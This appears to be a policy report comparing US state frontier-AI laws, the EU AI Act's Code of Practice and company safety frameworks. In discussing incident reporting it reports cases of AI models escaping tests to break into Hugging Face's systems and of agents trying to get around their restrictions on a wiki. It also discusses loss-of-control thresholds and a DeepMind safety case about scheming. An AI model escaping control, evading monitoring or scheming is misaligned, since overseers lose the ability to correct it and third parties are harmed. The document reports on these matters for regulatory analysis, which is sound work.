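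The auditor would not have to decide whether a threshold was strict enough. If a developer decided to act only when a model could guide a complete novice through every step of making a nerve agent, the auditor could confirm that the developer had followed this rule, even if most chemists thought it far too lax. The law firm Akerman compares the approach to federal securities law because the state requires disclosure but doesn't judge which models are good or bad.

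Incident reporting is in a separate section that the audit does not directly cover. If a developer decided that a breach like the one at Hugging Face was not a critical safety incident, the auditor would have no clear duty to review that decision. The auditor could still check whether the developer followed its own procedure for identifying incidents, because the framework must describe one. The legislature may have intended a broader audit, because Illinois can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own law only if that standard requires audits of incident reporting as well as risk assessment.

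The act's main sections contain no general rulemaking power like New York's. The Illinois General Assembly encouraged developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold, but did not require it.

### Connecticut's narrower definition

Connecticut's version applies only to whistleblower protections. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) bars frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a serious public danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 1, 2027. The frontier AI section does not require a framework, a transparency report or an incident report, and its maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation.

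The definition uses California's figures but has only two pathways: help with weapons, and unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks. An employee who warned that a model could evade its developer's control would have to explain what attack or crime might follow. That will often be easy, because an escaped model would be most dangerous if it then attacked something, but it may not be possible when the feared harm is an accident.

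Connecticut's law is also the only one of the four that defines "cyberattack". A model must gain unauthorized access and also impair the integrity or availability of data or a system, so copying a company's secrets without altering anything is not a cyberattack, though it might be theft. Connecticut's exclusion for public information is also broader than California's. It applies if the information is available from any source other than "the foundation model", so a developer might be able to cite a competitor's chatbot as the source, which California's wording does not allow.

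### The value and cost of uniform wording

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common regulatory model, while Mondaq's summary calls the New York act "another unique state standard". Both descriptions are partly true, because California, New York and Illinois share a definition of catastrophic risk but differ in their deadlines, agencies and audits.

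The shared definition helps developers most with frameworks and risk assessments. A developer can assess one set of dangers and publish largely the same documents for all three states. Under New York's first version, it would have had to consider arson for New York and attacks with 51 to 99 casualties for California. It could have covered both in one assessment, so the shared definition saves some work, but probably not much. Courts may benefit more, because judges in New York and Illinois can learn from a California ruling on what "single incident" means, even though they don't have to follow it.

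The different deadlines are less of a problem because a developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours can send much the same report to California, well before its 15-day deadline.

Uniform wording mainly weakens incident reporting. If a model breaks into another company's network in 2027 and hurts nobody, its developer can rely on the absence of injury to avoid reporting the incident in all three states. If even one state had a broader reporting trigger, that state would receive the facts and might be able to share them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, but this can't help with incidents that no developer has to report.

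Uniform wording also prevents officials from comparing a broader rule with a narrower one. If New York had kept its requirement to report warning signs while California required reports only of harm, officials could have seen after a year or two whether the broader rule produced valuable reports or mostly false alarms. Incident reports are short, so the extra burden on developers might have been small, although deciding which events showed an increased risk would have taken more work.

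The three laws also share drafting problems, including the undefined "serious injury", which each legislature would have to fix separately. If California widens its incident reporting, as the recommendations Newsom released in November 2026 propose, New York's office might make some of the same changes by regulation, but Illinois would probably need a new law.

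## The European Union's broader term, "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess large-scale dangers and report serious incidents. Its central term, "systemic risk", has no casualty or dollar threshold and covers harms that the state laws leave out, including damage to fundamental rights. The rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules.

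### The definition in Article 3(65)

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk has three elements:

- it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models;
- it has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole";
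- it can spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the businesses that build products on a model.

High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. *Systemic risk* (Sayssa, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the US state laws.

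The first element narrows the definition more than it seems to. If a model gave bad medical advice and 60 patients died, the harm would concern public health, but the developer could argue that the danger is not specific to high-impact capabilities because much weaker models also give bad medical advice. California's working group similarly recommended focusing on marginal risk, although it compared AI models with older technology, while the EU compares advanced models with weaker ones.

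The reference to the EU market could also exclude some harms. A chemical attack that killed 60 people in Chicago would exceed California's severity threshold, but its effect on the EU market might be small. A developer would gain little by arguing that the EU definition excludes such an attack, because a model that can help with it could also be used for one in Berlin.

The Act doesn't specify how large a "significant" impact is, but it defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A developer therefore can't dismiss a pandemic just because it is very unlikely, which it might be able to do under SB 53.

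An introductory passage of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives examples of systemic risk, including weapons development, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. The table compares the EU and California definitions using cases from earlier in this report.

| Case | Catastrophic risk in California? | Systemic risk in the EU? |
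|---|---|---|
| A hacker directs a model through a cyberattack that does $2 billion in damage | No, because a human is in charge | Yes, if the model's advanced capabilities made the attack possible |
| A model helps scammers talk lonely people out of their savings | No | Probably, if it could manipulate people on a large scale |
| A model produces thousands of sexualized deepfakes an hour | No | Unclear, because weaker models can also make them |
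| A model's bad medical advice kills 60 patients | Probably not | Unclear, for the same reason |

### How the Code of Practice narrows the task

Developers need more guidance to test a model for harm to "society as a whole." The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides it in a chapter on safety and security. Independent experts prepared the Code, and developers may sign it or show in another way that they comply with the Act. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, regulators will assume that developers who follow the Code meet the Act's requirements, but the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

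Every company that signs the chapter must assess four risks:

- **Weapons:** a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making them much easier for amateurs.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offense:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

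The first three resemble the pathways in California's SB 53, but the Code's version of cyber offense includes helping a human attacker, which SB 53 leaves out. Manipulation has no counterpart in SB 53.

The company must then list further risks that its model could pose, based on the five kinds of harm in the Act (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society). The Code's examples include major accidents, public mental health, privacy, the environment, "non-human welfare", democratic processes and the concentration of power. The company must also consider past incidents, near misses and anything relevant that the AI Office has told it.

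Next, the developer analyzes each risk on the list, considering how fast the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a few people could set it off. It also considers what might cause the harm, such as a model's tendency to deceive or its access to physical machinery. Finally, it decides which of the risks are systemic. A developer therefore has to consider its model's effect on mental health, but it may conclude that the effect is not a systemic risk and assess it no further. The broad definition produces four compulsory assessments and a longer list of risks that the developer must fully assess only if it judges them systemic.

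The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, it normally defines tiers based on what a model can do, such as guiding a trained biologist or guiding a novice. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer explains why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests. As under SB 53, two companies could set quite different tiers.

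If a signatory judges a model's risks unacceptable, the Code requires it to stop developing, selling or using the model until it has dealt with those risks. SB 53 has no such requirement. The signatory must also justify its criteria for judging risks to the AI Office, which can object to them. California requires only that a company publish its criteria.

The Code also requires a signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, and to state its assumptions. None of the state laws requires developers to predict when their models will become more dangerous.

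### What the AI Office receives and what the public can read

The Code's two main documents are a framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, and a Model Report, which applies that framework to a particular model.

| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The full text within five business days of its approval | A summary, if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
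| Model Report | The full text by the time the model goes on the market, except for anything national security law requires the company to remove | A summary, on the same condition |
| Serious incident report | A first report within 2 to 15 days, then updates | Nothing |
| Detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards | The records, if it asks for them | Nothing |

A Model Report contains much more than a transparency report under SB 53. It must include every test result relevant to the model's systemic risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and what could make that explanation wrong. It must also describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, a company generally has to update the report at least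 every six months. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days late.

The public gets much less information, because a company has to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove commercially sensitive information. SB 53's publication duties for large developers have no such necessity condition. EU officials may therefore learn far more than California's, even though the EU rules guarantee the public less.

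Europeans can read what large developers covered by both laws publish under California's law, but those documents need to cover only catastrophic risk. If a company found that its new model was extremely good at manipulating voters, it would have to tell the AI Office, but the public might see only a general description or nothing.

Some of this information could reach US officials. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the Act lets the Commission share it with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements.

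The Code is weaker on models that a company uses only internally. It requires a Model Report when a model goes on the market, so these models may not need one. California's internal-use summaries cover them from the start, though only for catastrophic risk.

### Serious incidents

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the following:

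- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition covers even a single death, so it includes many events far below California's figure of 50 people. A developer can't exclude a $900 million loss on the grounds that it is less than $1 billion, although it might dispute whether a $100,000 loss is serious. Like California's categories, the definition mostly requires harm to have happened already.

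The developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines, which run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
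| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

A company must report harm if it reasonably suspects that its model caused it. The first report must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Unlike a report in California, the final report must analyze the root cause.

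The five-day deadline is hard to interpret because cybersecurity breaches are not on the Act's list of harms. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* treats them as serious incidents in their own right. But under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A developer could therefore argue that a theft of model weights is reportable only if it leads to one of the four harms in Article 3(49). The AI Office could answer that the company promised to report such thefts when it signed the Code. That answer is sensible, since the separate deadline would otherwise add little, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule that the Act's definitions prevail.

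Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, but the AI Office may learn of them through the Model Report. A company must update that report if it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include a near miss involving the company's own model or a similar one. An escape at OpenAI could therefore oblige Anthropic to revisit its report, an effect that no state reporting duty has.

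Companies may hesitate to report if they expect to be punished for it. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to penalties, and says it is uncertain whether the principle will hold in practice.

### Would the Hugging Face breach be reportable?

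Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI had not released one of them, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act did not yet cover this model and required no report about it. That argument would not work for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI had already put it on the EU market.

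Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a different view from a Commission official, who said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree, and the text supports them because it has no exception for escaped models. But a model that is attacking another company's servers is hard to describe as "used for research".

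OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, which commits them to tracking and reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Code takes its basic terms from the Act, so OpenAI could raise the same objection about unreleased models again.

Even if the Act applies, it is unclear whether the breach caused a type of harm that the Act covers. Nobody was injured, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. The breach might count if it seriously harmed the company's property or exposed personal data in violation of EU law, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence of broad access to customers' data. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits much better. OpenAI knew of its models' role by July 21 at the latest, so under that category its first report would have been due by July 26.

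*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. This conclusion seems right under the Code but less certain under the Act alone. Either way, the case for reporting is stronger than in California, because nobody in the EU has to prove deception or an increase in catastrophic risk.

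### What the companies told the Commission

Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials did not say whether these notifications were formal incident reports.

OpenAI did file a formal report about another case. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) describes how agents took over DseWiki, a collaborative German website for developers, between May 11 and July 2. The agents used it as a message board, and some tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit the site's security flaws. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an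 incident report but declined to say when, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI reported the case before the researchers published their findings.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did not file a formal report about a third case, the RubyGems incident, named after a public repository of software packages. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

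DseWiki shows that the EU rules can lead to a report on an event with no known injuries and no catastrophic loss. The public still learned almost nothing from the report, since the details came from the researchers. RubyGems shows that even a company that has signed the Code might not report every incident.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, an issue that has little to do with systemic risk. A company can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and the AI Office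 can go on to evaluate the model itself.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story. According to Bot Mutiny's account of that article, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had judged the documents that the two companies volunteered to be insufficient. Virkkunen's description closely matches the first set of requests, from August, so she may have been referring to those.

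Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission asked about the breaches in October and also asked whether they had affected organizations in the EU. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

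The same sources said the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. This legal theory avoids some of the trouble with the research exclusion. The Commission would not have to prove that either company missed a reporting deadline, but it would still have to explain why the duty to assess risk applied before release.

The possible fines are much larger than California's $1 million per violation. Bloomberg puts the maximum at 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, which would be $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. The Commission may be reluctant to impose such a fine because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies.

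### The companies' objections

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, complained of unclear and overlapping rules and asked the Commission to delay major parts of the Act for two years. Mistral nevertheless agreed to sign the Code.

Meta refused to sign that month. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. xAI criticized the Code's copyright provisions and signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter deals with systemic risk, so the breadth of the term cannot have been xAI's main objection.

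Lawyers who advise companies have made more specific complaints. Latham & Watkins calls the Code's obligations "extensive" and warns that its rules on compliance and audits may conflict with how companies already organize this work. The firm also finds the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, though it notes this gives developers some leeway. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of undefined and vague terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident.

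The EU's broader definition accounts for less of the workload than it first appears to. Most of the work comes from testing models, writing Model Reports and keeping them current. If the EU adopted California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, a signatory would still have to do nearly all of this for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It would save work mainly on manipulation and on the search for further risks. The Code also removes some of the work by letting smaller companies give less detail and letting developers reuse assessments that are still appropriate.

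The complaint about vagueness is stronger. Gomez and colleagues point out that to use the fundamental rights category, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation in EU law, work out what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach that it could detect in its own data. "Serious harm" to health is similarly vague because developers have no agreed way to measure seriousness. A developer whose chatbot has distressed thousands of users could reasonably report all of these cases, a few, or none.

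## The thresholds developers set for themselves

SB 53 requires large developers to describe capability thresholds in their frameworks but lets them choose the thresholds. Many had already agreed, in commitments linked to the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that the companies then chose their thresholds ad hoc and gave little justification for them.

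OpenAI and Anthropic now each have two documents, a voluntary safety policy and a framework written for regulators. A company can therefore use one definition of harm for its own decisions and another for legal compliance. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its "frontier AI framework", and the company can argue that this term covers only the document written for regulators.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

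OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and designates it as its framework under SB 53. The document is also OpenAI's public summary under the EU's Code of Practice. The framework covers risks of "severe harm", including the risk that a model will materially contribute to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in property damage or losses from a single incident.

OpenAI uses California's figures but leaves out serious injuries. A chemical attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would pass California's threshold but not OpenAI's. The omission may have no legal effect, because OpenAI writes that its definition "includes" such risks and elsewhere promises to cover catastrophic risks as California defines them. Still, a reader can't tell from the definition whether OpenAI assesses attacks that would injure many people and kill few.

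In other respects OpenAI's framework is broader than California's statute. OpenAI wrote one document for both California and the EU, so the framework also covers harmful manipulation and help for human cyberattackers, which the EU's Code includes but California's law doesn't require. OpenAI discloses little about manipulation, however. It calls its approach "exploratory", sets no tiers, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

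For the other three categories, OpenAI defines three tiers of capability. The lowest describes models that add little danger. The table summarizes the two higher tiers.

| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Lets small organizations scale up attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
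| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process for a biological threat by itself |
| Loss of control | Does complex, sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |

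None of these tiers specifies a number of casualties or an amount of damage. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm in all three categories, but an outsider can't tell from the tiers how likely a Tier 2 model is to contribute to more than 50 deaths.

For the weapons category, OpenAI compares a novice using the model with a baseline of a novice who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Compared with today's tools, each new model might seem to add little, because earlier chatbots already help. California's exclusion for public information avoids the same problem by not letting developers cite another foundation model as the source.

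OpenAI's tests can help rule out that a model has reached a tier, but a model that passes them has not necessarily reached it. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. It makes the final decision by "holistic judgment", so two careful people could reach different decisions from the same test results.

OpenAI's older document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), also concerns "severe harm". OpenAI writes in the newer framework that the older one "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk" and doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds. OpenAI intends the newer framework to meet baseline legal requirements, while OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

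This separation could affect enforcement. Fortune reported, for example, that The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on wording in the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI called ambiguous. If the same dispute arose today, OpenAI could argue that SB 53 requires it to follow only the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Complying with that document would be easier, because its section on safety measures says they will be tailored to a model's capability and doesn't specify a fixed set of measures for any tier.

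OpenAI still uses the *Preparedness Framework* for major decisions. On September 1, 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet that framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human direction. The "Critical" threshold has the same wording as Tier 3 in the newer framework, so Astra presumably reached that tier as well.

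Astra also shows how a capability threshold can relate to the legal definition. California lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one of its pathways, and a model that could break into many critical systems could plausibly cause more than $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI's threshold depends only on what the model can do, so OpenAI did not need to estimate the damage to apply it.

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

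### Anthropic's compliance framework and voluntary policy

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, and was the first major AI company to detail its plans for SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; AI sabotage; and loss of control. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says that the company's older Responsible Scaling Policy will remain voluntary and reflect what it considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements.

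The voluntary policy covers less on cyberattacks than the compliance framework does. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic described a possible threshold for destructive cyberattacks in version 2.2 but postponed setting it, then dropped the category in version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic still tests for these capabilities, but its voluntary policy doesn't commit it to adding safeguards when a model reaches a certain level.

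The voluntary policy also has a threshold for AI research, which California's definition doesn't mention. A model meets it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that this means doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Researchers might write code twice as fast without doubling the rate of progress because they have to wait for computing time. Under SB 53, faster research matters only if it could lead to harm through a listed pathway, such as a model evading its developer's control.

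Even this threshold, which includes numbers, requires judgment. In February, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out confidently and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

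Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, the old threshold covered help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model crosses the new one only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. ConductAtlas says Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but on an ordinary reading the new threshold is harder to meet. A model that helped a competent team work much faster, without replacing the best specialists, might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

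Anthropic could argue that SB 53's duty to justify material changes applies only to its compliance framework, not to its voluntary policy. But it publishes a log of changes to the policy, so outsiders can at least see when a threshold changes.

### "Severe harm" at Google DeepMind

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". Unlike OpenAI's thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, this one also depends on how much harm would follow, so DeepMind has to decide how much harm is severe.

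A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Outside reviewers found that the safety case never defined "severe harm" (Barrett et al., 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*).

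A DeepMind paper from April 2025 gave a partial definition of severe harms, describing them as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". At the extremes, DeepMind counted the permanent destruction of humanity as severe but not a self-driving car crash, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. It wrote that society should decide which harms in between are severe.

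DeepMind reasonably argues that a company shouldn't decide this alone. But the reviewers replied that without a consensus in society, DeepMind had to state what scale of harm its safety case covered, since nobody can review a claim that a model won't cause severe harm unless they know what counts as severe. Since DeepMind wrote that passage, California and New York have both enacted a threshold far lower than harm to "humanity" would ordinarily suggest. An attack that killed 60 people in one city could count under either state's law. The safety case did not explain how the two standards relate.

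To continue their work, the reviewers wrote their own definition. They drew on New York's RAISE Act and on a scale from the UK government's National Protective Security Authority, which advises on security threats.

| Source | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York, "catastrophic risk" | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths | More than $1 billion in property damage or losses |
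| UK security authority, "severe" | 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds in economic impact |
| The reviewers, "severe harm" | More than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion in economic impact |
| Google DeepMind, "severe harm" | No number | No number |

Every definition except DeepMind's requires the harm to come from a single incident. An attack that killed 70 people would meet the state laws' severity threshold but would not be "severe" on the UK scale. The gap is wider for injuries, since 60 serious injuries can be enough in California, while the UK scale requires thousands of casualties. California's threshold for deaths and injuries is fairly low by comparison, although the UK scale is only one national scale and was designed for another purpose. The UK scale may cover more kinds of financial harm because it counts economic impact,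 and a week-long outage could cost businesses billions in lost sales without damaging any property.

The choice of definition also affects whether DeepMind's argument holds. One of its premises was that a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which nobody hid anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

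CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the claim that severe harm requires stealth only if severe harm starts at around $1 billion, rather than at a lasting setback for humanity. DeepMind's safety case doesn't make clear which definition it uses. The Knight Capital loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold, so it doesn't show that severe harm can happen without stealth, though it shows how quickly an ordinary error can become expensive.

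The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the safety case, which made their review possible. But they had limited contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as research. The same problem could arise elsewhere, because OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

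### Scoring twelve frameworks

Frameworks across the industry often lack numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyze and reduce risks, and how they govern this process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the paper provides a score, quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and suggested improvements.

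Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best performer on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores aren't only the result of criteria that no company could meet.

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to express this as a probability and a severity. For example, a company might promise to keep the yearly chance of its model contributing to more than 50 deaths below 1 in 10,000. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The EU's Code requires companies to justify their criteria for accepting risk, but it doesn't prescribe a numerical limit of this kind.

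If a company stated its risk tolerance, outsiders could check whether its thresholds and safeguards are strict enough to meet it, and could see any later weakening. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the industry lower its standards together.

The scores have limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written rather than what they did, gave credit for commitments regardless of their quality, and had to make subjective judgments. They did the work at SaferAI, a group that evaluates AI risk management, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was also lead author of the proposal they took their criteria from. The evaluation predates OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy,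 so the individual scores may be out of date.

### Translating thresholds into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a common unit for comparing these thresholds. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they would estimate how much a model adds to expected yearly harm, which is the average harm weighted by the probability of each outcome. An auditor could then compare OpenAI's thresholds, which describe what a model can do, with DeepMind's, which describe how much harm would follow. At present, a model could reach OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold without reaching DeepMind's.

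The method starts by dividing a danger into pathways, such as ransomware attacks on hospitals. For each pathway, the expected harm in a year is:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

If an attack has several stages that must all succeed, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given that the earlier ones worked. If attackers can get through a stage either by phishing, with a chance *p* of success, or by exploiting a software flaw, with a chance *q*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

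The next step is to do the calculation with and without AI, subtract the second result from the first, and add up the differences across all pathways. The last step adjusts for how the developer releases the model. Ordinary public access through the developer's servers has a value of 1. Limiting access to vetted customers has a lower value, while publishing the model's weights can have a higher one, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

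As an invented example, suppose criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks on hospitals each year without AI. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of getting into the network, then a 40 percent chance of reaching important servers, then a 10 percent chance of locking the data before anyone stops it. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2 percent. If each of the 20 successful attacks costs $5 million, the expected harm is $100 million a year.

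A new model makes attacks easier, so criminals attempt 2,000 of them. The chance of success at the last stage rises to 15 percent, which brings the overall chance to 3 percent. The 60 successful attacks cost $300 million, so the model adds $200 million a year. If the developer offered the model only to vetted customers, and this cut the added harm to a fifth, the model would add $40 million a year.

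None of these attacks comes near $1 billion, so none would count as catastrophic in California, no matter how many there were. Anterola and colleagues use the state thresholds as a benchmark but acknowledge that their method adds up harm over a year, while SB 53 counts property damage from a single incident.

For AI research, they would instead measure the rate of AI progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. They think one minimum threshold of this kind could cover what OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind already describe. By contrast, OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold has no equivalent at the other two companies.

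### When severity and expected harm disagree

Two dangers can rank in opposite orders under a severity threshold and an expected-harm calculation. Suppose a developer is assessing two models, each of which could cause deaths in the coming year through one of California's listed pathways.

| | Chance of the incident | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Over 50 people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
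| Model A | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
| Model B | 99% | 40 | 39.6 | No |

If a 1 percent chance is "foreseeable and material", the developer must treat Model A as a catastrophic risk. The developer can leave Model B out of its catastrophic risk assessment if the incident could not foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, even though Model B's expected death toll is about four times as high.

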